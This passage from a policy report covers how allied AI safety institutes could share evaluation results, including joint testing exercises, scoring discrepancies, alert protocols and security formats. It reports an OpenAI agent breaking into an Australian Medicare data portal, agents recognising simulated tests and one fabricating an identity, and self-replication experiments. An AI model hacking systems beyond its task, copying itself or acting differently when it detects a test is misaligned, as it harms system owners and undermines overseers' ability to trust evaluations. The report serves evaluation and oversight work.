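*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that working together on how to run evaluations is unlikely to push the most advanced AI further ahead, because evaluations measure a system without improving it. If this holds for rivals, it should hold more easily for allies. The main exception is tests of a model's offensive cyber skill, which may require the partners to reveal sensitive information. This is a large exception, because allies have the most reason to want fast results from those tests.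 The argument therefore supports sharing methods in general and plain findings, but it does not justify sending attack transcripts or jailbreaks to a wide group.

### Everyone running the same test

Successful sharing could tempt smaller institutes to adopt the methods of whichever institute sends them the most, and any mistake in those methods would then spread to every institute using them. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" and argues that several institutes should examine the same questions in a field this young. The paper adds that an institute may find it harder to change course once others have adopted its plans.

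AISI built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin. The range still contained a misconfiguration. If nine other institutes had copied it, the ten results would have agreed with one another, and a minister would naturally have taken that agreement as strong confirmation, even though all ten shared the same flaw.

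Institutes still need some common practice to compare results. Under the Network's July 2026 guidance, evaluators comparing models should always score the answers in the same way, but they need not use the same prompts and settings, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Institutes can therefore agree on scoring and still try different ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

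Keeping test tasks private also helps, since an institute that can't copy another institute's tasks has to write its own. This duplicates work. Most members don't have the resources to build another Zero Energy, but they could build smaller tests aimed at the same danger. When one member reports an alarming finding, another with access to the model could check it using tasks the first didn't help design. The warning should go out, marked as unconfirmed, before that second test is finished.

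## Making results from different countries comparable

A second institute can check a finding only if it knows how the first one produced it. Suppose British testers report that a model succeeded in 83% of attempts at a set of hacking tasks, and Japanese testers report 87%. The gap could come from a different prompt, a stricter grader, a slightly different version of the model, or luck.

Members of the Network have run three joint exercises to find out how much such differences matter. They were studying their own methods more than the models, so the disagreements are the most useful findings.

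### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results for its first meeting, in San Francisco. Members knew that at least two of the benchmarks were too easy to tell good models apart, but this didn't matter because they were testing their own procedures.

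The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's output and used software that extracted its final answer in different ways. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

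The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model makes something up. The teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7.

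Each of these scores is correct for its own prompt. But the British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, while Britain reported a margin of error of 0.4 points and the United States one of 0.3. These margins covered only chance variation within one setup. A reader who took them as the full uncertainty would have concluded that the two countries had tested different models.

Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages.

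### The multilingual exercise of February 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which addressed the language problem. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the findings in Paris.

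The members tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, held up equally well in ten languages, including English. The tests covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them in all ten languages, and another language model graded the answers. Each member then had people check the grades in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing setup changed the results.

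In a separate cybersecurity part, Britain tested Mistral Large. The model attempted each of the 40 hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for 800 attempts in total. It also answered each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times.

The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, with some outliers in categories such as privacy. Human reviewers found grading errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A safeguard may therefore seem to work in Farsi only because the automatic grader misjudges Farsi answers. The reviewers also disagreed about what counted as a safe answer, even within one language.

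In the cybersecurity part, the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used the same testing tool, Inspect, so they spent less time than in the pilot working out why their results differed.

### The agents exercise of July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents. Members published it on 17 July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The nine members that took part did not include the United States, although the exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench.

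Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and a "pass" meant the agent behaved safely. On average, the larger model passed 46% of the time and the smaller one 23%. Two other models acted as judges, and people graded the same transcripts. The better judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, some agents started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which people counted as a fail and some judges as a pass. With that much disagreement, two governments could report quite different pass rates from identical transcripts.

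Human grades were also an imperfect standard. The graders disagreed on questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The members also ran each test only once per language and model, and translation mistakes broke some of the agents' tools.

Britain led the cybersecurity strand and ran it with the EU AI Office and Australia. They gave two open models ten attempts at each task in Cybench and in Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, though raw scores dropped somewhat. The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. With standard settings, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and about 11% on Cybench, so a claim that a model is good at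 hacking tasks means little unless it names the benchmark.

Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also added almost nothing. But by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in the AI Security Institute's network test. A budget that is generous for one model may be far too small for the next, so members have to keep revising the figure they agree on.

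Faults in the tests caused some of the models' failures. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and that mistake caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Testers also searched the transcripts of failed Intercode attempts for signs of a faulty test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, and found them in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Some of those tasks were still solvable another way, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

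### Singapore and South Korea, June 2026

Members appear to have published only one later exercise, between two countries. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents doing ordinary office work, such as handling refunds or welcoming new staff, would reveal confidential information when no one was attacking them.

Singapore and South Korea tested the same three models on the same twelve scenarios, using the same judge and criteria. Each ran every scenario ten times per model. But each country built its own software for running the agents, connecting them to tools and simulating the user. Comparing their results is therefore the best available test of what happens when two institutes follow one plan separately.

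On the six scenarios that Singapore wrote, Model B did everything correctly in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in South Korea. The gap of 23 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 6 to 41, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent when they repeat only six scenarios. The two countries' safety results were nearly identical, with Model B avoiding every leak in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in South Korea. An ally could have relied on either country's finding that Model B avoided leaks in these scenarios, but not on either country's figure for how well it did the work.

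Part of another gap comes from how Singapore counted unfinished runs. On the Korean scenarios, Model C did everything correctly in 65% of Singapore's runs and 50% of South Korea's. Singapore had left out eight runs that hit its step limit, while no South Korean run was cut off in this way. If those eight count as failures, Singapore's figure falls to 57% and the gap shrinks by more than half.

### Common tools and written guidance

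Testing software removes some of these differences. Inspect, from Britain, and Moonshot, from Singapore, send questions to a model, handle errors and log the results in a standard form. Institutes that use these tools don't have to write their own code for these steps and risk adding errors, and a second institute can rerun a test without rebuilding it. But each institute still has to choose the prompt, the budget and the rule for unfinished runs, so two institutes that both use Inspect can still get different scores.

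Draft guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, covers more of those choices. The draft, NIST AI 800-2, deals with automated benchmark tests and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy alone is not enough and that testers should treat reliability as a separate goal. This matters to an ally because a model that always solves the same half of the tasks poses a different problem from one that might solve any of them on a given day.

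The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. It recommends keeping full logs of the model's work and the judge's, and labelling each log as a practice run or a final one. It also advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a host may run a compressed or badly configured copy of a model that performs worse than the original. That check is harder before a release, when only the developer may have scores to compare with.

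The guidance also describes preregistration as good practice, meaning that testers write down their experiments and draft the report before they get the model. This suits a fast exchange because the sender and recipient can agree on what a score will mean before the tests are run.

The Network has not published a standard form to send with a result. The guidance and the exercises contain enough information to design one, and it would fit on a page.

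| Field | What the sender fills in | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, who hosted it, any compression | Different hosts can serve the same model with different abilities |
| Test version | Name, version, code used, known faults | A wrong file name can look like a weak model |
| Settings | Randomness ("temperature"), reasoning effort, prompt, safeguards on or off | One model's Intercode score fell by 39% as testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 |
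| Tools | Software and internet access given to the model | Without its Python tool, the same model used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and how unfinished runs count | Leaving out unfinished runs can raise a score |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success | The other model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some tries and failed them on others |
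| Scorer | Person, program or model; the criteria; how often people agreed with it | A lenient judge makes a model look safer |
| Uncertainty | The interval, how the sender calculated it, and the number of separate tasks | Small gaps between scores are often just chance |

Testing software already logs many of these details, so it could fill in much of the form automatically. Recipients who can't see the exact prompt should at least know whether it was basic or heavily tuned. That information would have explained much of the gap on SQuAD2.0.

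A form won't catch every error. Singapore would have filled it in honestly in 2024 and still sent out 89.9%, because nobody yet knew about the fault. The three teams found it by sharing code and logs over several weeks, which is too long for a channel meant to deliver results within hours. Each result therefore needs a version number, so that the sender can correct it later and recipients can tell which figure is current.

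### When two scores really differ

Return to the British score of 83% and the Japanese score of 87%, and suppose that each country made 100 attempts under identical conditions. For 83 successes in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 89%. To compare the two countries, an analyst works out the uncertainty of the difference:

- The difference is 0.87 − 0.83 = 0.04.
- Its standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 0.050.
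- The 95% interval is 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.050, or roughly −6 to +14 percentage points.

The interval includes zero, so the two scores do not show a real difference. A true gap of 10 points would also fit the data, so they don't show that the results are the same either. Each country would need about 1,250 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. That many attempts would be practical for multiple-choice questions but probably not for long attacks on a simulated network.

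The calculation above is reasonable if a country tried 100 different tasks once each. If it instead tried ten tasks ten times each, it has learned a lot about those ten tasks but much less about hacking in general. In the extreme case, a model always solves eight of the ten tasks and always fails the other two. Its 80 successes in 100 attempts then give no more information about hacking in general than 8 successes in 10, for which the interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

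Better statistical models estimate how hard each task is and separate that from the AI model's ability. The cybersecurity strand of the 2025 exercise used one called HiBayES, developed by British testers. In NIST AI 800-3, published in 2026, CAISI demonstrated a similar approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. These methods need results for each task, not just the total. An institute can share these results and keep the tasks private by replacing the questions with numbered labels.

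The precision an ally needs depends on how it will use the result. French guidance summarised by the AI Security Institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first which results would change the next step. A hospital network would bring forward its software updates whether the result was 83% or 87%, but a government that wants to rank two companies' models needs far better data.

### Opposite verdicts on the same models

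Differences in definitions can make results harder to compare than differences in scores do. Two Chinese research groups reached apparently opposite conclusions about self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models at Fudan University. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 9 of 10.

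Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab assessed 18 models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and concluded that none had crossed a red line (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). For self-replication, it placed most models in its green zone, where it considers the risk manageable. The exceptions were some reasoning models in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger precautions. Neither Llama 3.1 70B nor Qwen2.5-72B is a reasoning model, so both were apparently in the green zone.

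The papers suggest that the two groups tested different things. The Fudan team told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and checked whether it could. The Shanghai test seems to have asked agents to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory's later update, reports that agents in the earlier experiment could do this by expanding the service where it was, so they had no need to copy themselves. A model may be able to replicate when told to and still not do it when an easier solution is available.

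The groups also defined success differently. The first Fudan experiment counted a separate working copy on the same machine, while the Shanghai definition requires a copy on other machines or clusters. This can't be the whole explanation, though. A second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), required each system to log in to a separate virtual machine, move its files there, install missing software and start the copy. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials.

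The two groups also used "red line" differently. For the Fudan team, a system crossed the line once it showed that it could copy itself. Shanghai AI Lab reserves its red line for intolerable outcomes, and considers where a model is running and where the threat comes from as well as what the model can do. A model could therefore copy itself in a laboratory without crossing Shanghai AI Lab's red line.

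Elicitation may have widened the gap. Pan and colleagues at Fudan built software that made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked before each action. They argue that earlier tests by companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed to bring out what models could do, and that the companies disclosed too little about their software for others to check. Pan and colleagues published their own design in full, which makes their result easier to test.

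Both groups can therefore be right. If an exchange had sent only "red line crossed" or "red line not crossed", its members would have thought the experts disagreed about the facts, when the experts mostly disagreed about which question to ask. A result such as "copied itself on the same machine in 9 of 10 attempts when told to" is nearly as short and much harder to misread.

A single success proves that a system can copy itself, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a system that fails all ten trials could still have a true success rate as high as about 28%. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded in the second Fudan study may have needed more trials.

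### Models that recognise a test

A complete form and a large sample still don't help much if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In the English part of the 2025 agents exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one in which the agent appeared to detect that its environment was simulated. In one, the agent made up an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and then advised using such simulations responsibly.

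That agent may have looked worse than it would have in real life, since it might have refused if it had thought the application was real. The more familiar worry is that a model will behave well because someone is watching, or hide an ability in order to avoid restrictions. Testers therefore can't correct for the problem by adjusting every score in one direction. In its guidance, the Network tells evaluators to report any sign in the transcripts that a model knew it was being tested, but warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

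Results from different countries are also harder to compare when models can tell they are being tested, because some test environments look more artificial than others. Singapore and South Korea disguised file paths and local addresses to make their simulations convincing, but Baek and colleagues still saw agents behave as if they knew they were being tested. If a model recognises one country's test and not the other's, two institutes using the same reporting form could accurately report different behaviour.

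A model that takes over a simulated network without cheating has the skill, whether or not it knew the network was fake, but one that fails or refuses may have done so only because it recognised the test. To partly allow for this, an ally should trust a warning more than an all-clear, and ask for a second test in a differently built environment before accepting an all-clear.

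## Moving a result across borders within hours

An institute can send an unconfirmed warning before a second test is finished only if members have already agreed who receives it, what it contains and how the sender can withdraw it. In 2026, a warning involving Australia took a long time because no such agreement existed.

### A breach in June, a warning in September

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

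| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 4 |
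| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 4 |

The agent took public and non-public data, though OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

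More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and no exchange between governments would have sped that up. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and it has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

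The email also went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and it arrived at 2.42 in the morning. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, but it did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would presumably be the country's contact in an exchange of test results, was among the last to hear.

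This was a security incident rather than a test result, and it caused little harm. But it happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and a test result sent to the same inbox would have waited just as long. A contact point staffed around the clock and a rule allowing early findings to be incomplete could have cut most of the 38 days between OpenAI's discovery and the news reaching the Australian prime minister's office.

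### What the law already requires

Two American states set deadlines for this kind of report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

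If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both at least two weeks before 10 September. But both laws require the report to go to a state office, and neither requires that office to warn a foreign government. The breach might not have been reportable anyway, because most of California's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic risk.

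The laws also don't cover the results that institutes would ordinarily share. A model that takes over a simulated network in a government laboratory has not caused an incident, so no incident deadline applies. Institutes would have to agree on their own deadline for sharing such results.

There is some demand for a system for rapid sharing. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for rapid incident reporting and secure channels for sharing emerging threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI had sent its Medicare warning to a public inbox. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident. In November,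 some governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which promises shared alerts but sets no deadline.

### From detection to correction

In the earlier example, an unreleased model took over a simulated hospital network in 9 of 12 attempts, three weeks before its launch. No government has published a timetable for sharing such a finding, so the one here is illustrative.

| Time | Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
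|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Detection | Compare the score with a threshold set beforehand and page the duty officer | Whether to stop the test |
| Hours 0–8 | Check for error | Rerun the scoring; search for leaked solutions, timeouts and missing files | Whether the successes are real |
| Hours 8–12 | Short alert | Fill in the model version, settings and score; deliver the message and log who opened it | Whether to send it, to whom, and with what advice |
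| Days 1–5 | Reproduction | Run a second institute's tasks | Which tasks to use, and whether the results agree |
| Day 14 | Full report | Produce the tables and compare them with the first alert | What the result means and what to leave out |
| Any time | Correction or withdrawal | Send the new version to everyone who got the old one | Whether the error changes the advice |

The first check only has to catch obvious errors. Someone reads a few of the nine successful transcripts to see whether the model broke in or just found a file with the answer. This check will miss subtler faults, like the one behind Singapore's low maths score in the 2024 pilot.

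The alert should fit on a phone screen. It could state that an unreleased model with its safeguards off took over a well-run hospital network in 9 of 12 attempts, that nobody has repeated the test, that the model may launch in three weeks, that hospitals should bring forward their security updates, and that the next message will come within 48 hours. A person has to approve the alert, because a mistaken one can hurt a company and make hospital staff spend a weekend on emergency work.

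Under the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, when a laboratory confirms a disease on a fixed list, British health officials get approval from the health ministry and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. If they strongly suspect a case but have no laboratory result yet, they may still discuss it with WHO. An AI exchange could likewise have "unconfirmed" and "confirmed" alerts, so that a cautious official could share a result before it is confirmed.

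Reproduction is the step most likely to fail. AISI needed about four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so five days is feasible for an institute that has the model, but most don't. If no second institute can get a copy before launch, another member's experts could still review the transcripts and scoring code at the first institute. That would catch cheating and scoring mistakes, though not every flaw in the simulated network. The alert should stay marked "unconfirmed" until someone runs a separate test.

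Withdrawing an alert takes preparation. By day five the warning may have passed from an institute to a health ministry and on to 200 hospitals, while the sender knows only about the institute. Each member therefore has to record where it forwarded an alert. The sender should explain what went wrong and whether hospitals can safely postpone the updates they had brought forward. Institutes that fear embarrassment will be slow to withdraw alerts, so it may help if members treat an occasional withdrawal as normal.

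### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar system for the United States alone. It adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The paper applies this practice to AI abilities that could seriously threaten public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, but that may also have defensive uses.

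The system has three roles. Finders, such as developers, government testers and independent researchers, discover and report a capability. A coordinator inside the US government collects and sorts the reports and passes on the noteworthy ones. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can respond to the danger. The system is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears of the capability.

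Two worked examples show how much the pace can vary. In the first, which needs an alert within hours, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and developers use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. In the second, which doesn't need such a fast alert, someone improves an openly available biology tool so that it helps noticeably with designing pathogens, and governments follow the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

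The comparison with software flaws is limited because a flaw is gone once users install a fix, but a capability remains. The developer can strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its launch, but open-weight models with similar capabilities will probably follow within months. Defenders therefore have to do most of the repair work by protecting their own systems, so informing them is more important than in ordinary vulnerability disclosure, where telling the software's maker provides much of the benefit.

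In an exchange between allies, the national institutes would be the main finders, and cybersecurity agencies and health ministries would be the defenders. The coordinator's role is harder to reproduce. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to appoint a coordinator, and either Congress or the president to decide which agencies lead on each risk, but nobody has that authority over ten governments. Each member would therefore have to name its own defenders and keep their contact details current.

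A single coordinator could also delay every urgent message. It seems safer for the finder to alert all eligible members at once and copy in the coordinator, which could then merge duplicate reports, arrange the second test and track corrections. That fits the 2024 proposal, which treats a central channel as the minimum and allows other routes.

### STIX, TAXII and the Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams already exchange urgent warnings by machine, and an AI exchange could borrow their tools.

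STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a message format that divides a warning into standard objects, such as a piece of malware, a vulnerability or an attacker, and records how they are connected, so software in another country can read the warning without anyone retyping it. Each object has an identifier and the time of its last change. It can also have a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a mark showing that the sender has revoked it.

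Those fields suit an unconfirmed AI warning well. An institute could send a finding with a confidence of 60, then raise it to 90 after a second test or revoke the finding, and every recipient's software would identify the record to update. STIX has no standard object for what an AI model can do, so members would have to write an extension, which the format allows, with fields for the model version, settings, token budget and number of attempts.

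TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for moving such messages over an encrypted web connection. A server holds collections of messages, and each member's software checks the collections it is allowed to read and downloads anything new. One collection could serve a small trusted group and another the full Network. Members receive an alert only when their software next checks. Software can check every minute, far more often than Services Australia's daily sweep, but someone still has to wake the duty officer if an alert arrives overnight.

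The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels for marking how widely a recipient may share a message. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it.

| Label | Who may read the message | Possible use in an AI exchange |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | An unrepaired flaw that a test uncovered |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Scores and settings before launch |
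| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it | A warning meant for hospitals |
| GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public | A finding without the developer's name |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The published report |

An institute worried about a developer's secrets would naturally choose the stricter of the two AMBER labels, but then the recipient could not warn any hospitals. Even plain AMBER may not be enough, because "clients" here means those who get cybersecurity services from the organisation, and an AI testing institute usually provides none. A national cybersecurity agency does, so alerts should go to that agency as well as to the institute, or carry explicit permission to warn named sectors.

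The labels depend on trust. They don't encrypt anything or replace government classification, and a careless recipient can forward a RED message as easily as a CLEAR one. *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* (Bogdanov, 2023) proposes a threat-sharing network for allies that would combine standard messages with technical controls on how recipients use the data. That would be more secure than an exchange that starts with existing formats and a list of telephone numbers, but harder to build.

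### How fast channels have performed

Since 2016, the United States has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes signs of cyberattacks among agencies, companies and foreign partners in real time, using the STIX format and the TAXII protocol. It is free to join. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audits it regularly, and the yearly figures come from the inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

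| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 audit found that sharing fell 93% from 2020 to 2022. The agency in charge partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped contributing over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. That partner had supplied about 9 million items. The recovery in 2024 also relied heavily on one contributor, a private company that provided 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one.

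The technology worked throughout. The channel shrank because contributors left and the agency did too little to recruit others. An AI exchange would start with even fewer contributors, because only a few institutes test unreleased models. In September 2026, one of the most important of them temporarily lost access. The partner's departure over security also shows that an exchange with weak protection can lose its best source even if nothing is stolen.

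The volume of information shared is a poor measure of success. An earlier audit, covering 2019 and 2020, found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*). The participants the inspector general interviewed for the 2025 report found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached gave feedback, and none was a federal agency.

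AIS also differs from an AI exchange in that computers can act on its messages automatically, for example by blocking a malicious internet address. If an evaluation finds that a new model can take over hospital networks, a person has to read the finding, judge it and telephone other people. Disease alerts are a closer match and have a longer record.

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a country has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event may be an international emergency. It also has 24 hours to answer when WHO asks whether a rumour is true, as *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains. These are legal duties, but WHO has no effective way to enforce them.

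Many countries miss the 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's requests. In 2019 WHO got an answer in time to 88% of its requests in its European region and 43% in the Americas, according to WHO (2020). In 2025 it sent 255 requests worldwide and got 61% of the answers in time, according to a WHO report cited in Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*. Countries may well be slower to volunteer bad news, which these figures don't measure, since they can lose trade and tourists over an outbreak. A government would have a similar reason to hesitate if one of its own companies had built the dangerous model.

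Alerting can improve quickly, though, even when response lags. Staff at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention issued an alert within 24 hours of verification for 10% of events in 2020 and about three-quarters in 2022, according to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*. But the share of events that got an initial response from the agency within a week of notification rose only from 2% to 12%. An AI exchange could have the same problem if alerts arrive overnight but hospitals take a month to install the updates. It should therefore record when recipients got each alert and what they did in response.

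### False alarms and the threshold for an alert

Speed makes mistakes more likely, and they add up across many tests. Suppose institutes run 40 independent tests in a year on models that lack the dangerous ability in question, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that the model has it. The chance of no false alarms in all 40 tests is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one is about 87%, and on average there would be two.

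Real tests are not fully independent. If several institutes share the same faulty scoring software, the average number of false alarms stays at two, but they arrive together.

Now suppose that 2 of the 40 tests involve a model that has the dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 80% of the time. Institutes would send an average of 1.6 correct alerts a year (2 × 0.8) and 1.9 false ones (38 × 0.05), so more than half of the alerts would be wrong. If institutes sent an alert only after a second, independent test was also positive, false alerts would fall to about 0.1 a year (38 × 0.05²). But correct alerts would fall to about 1.3 (2 × 0.8²), and all of them would come days later. Sending an unconfirmed alert first and a confirmation afterwards avoids most of this trade-off, if recipients treat the two differently.

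Health agencies can work with imperfect alerts. WHO assessed 472 events in 2025 and substantiated 396, so about one in six proved false or remained unproven. It also filters out most information before involving anyone else. In an average month, its staff scan 60,000 pieces of information, detect 1,000 relevant signals and carry out five rapid risk assessments (WHO, 2023).

Countries use four questions, listed in WHO's *Reporting events*, to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? A country that answers yes to any two must notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

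An AI version might ask these questions:

- Could the ability cause serious harm outside the test?
- Is it beyond what models already on sale can do?
- Could attackers in other countries soon get this model or a similar one?
- Would another government act differently this week if it knew?

Copying WHO's two-yes rule would probably produce too many alerts. A new open-weight model that only matched last year's best closed models would get a yes for both harm and availability, though defenders would learn nothing new. It seems better to require a yes to the last question and at least one other. Members could also keep a short list of events that always trigger an alert, such as an agent breaking into another country's systems, however little data it takes.

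Vague wording would undermine any such list. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too loose. Companies that fear liability may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others may not report because they don't know whether the law protects them. "Takes over a defended network of at least 20 machines without human help" is a narrower trigger than "significant cyber capability", but two institutes are far more likely to apply it the same way.

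Even with a shared trigger, recipients should set their own thresholds for acting. Suppose an attack would cost a hospital group €50 million, and early updates costing €1 million would prevent it. The updates are worth making if the chance of the attack is above 2% (1 ÷ 50). Disconnecting the hospitals from the internet might cost €20 million, so it would be worth doing only if the chance were above 40%. An unconfirmed alert could easily justify the updates without justifying the disconnection. The sender can't do this calculation for every hospital abroad, but it can state how likely it thinks the finding is to be true. Each hospital group would then multiply that figure by its own estimate of the chance that attackers get the model and target the group.

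## The shared security baseline: encryption, access control, audit and incident response

Governments share sensitive findings only with partners they trust to protect them. When one federal agency stopped trusting the US Automated Indicator Sharing channel to protect its information, it stopped contributing, and the channel lost most of its traffic. An exchange of test results would therefore need a security baseline, a set of minimum protections that every member applies to shared material. No group of allies has published one for AI evaluations. Members would have to build it from existing standards for AI companies, software products and classified documents.

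### What needs protecting, and from whom

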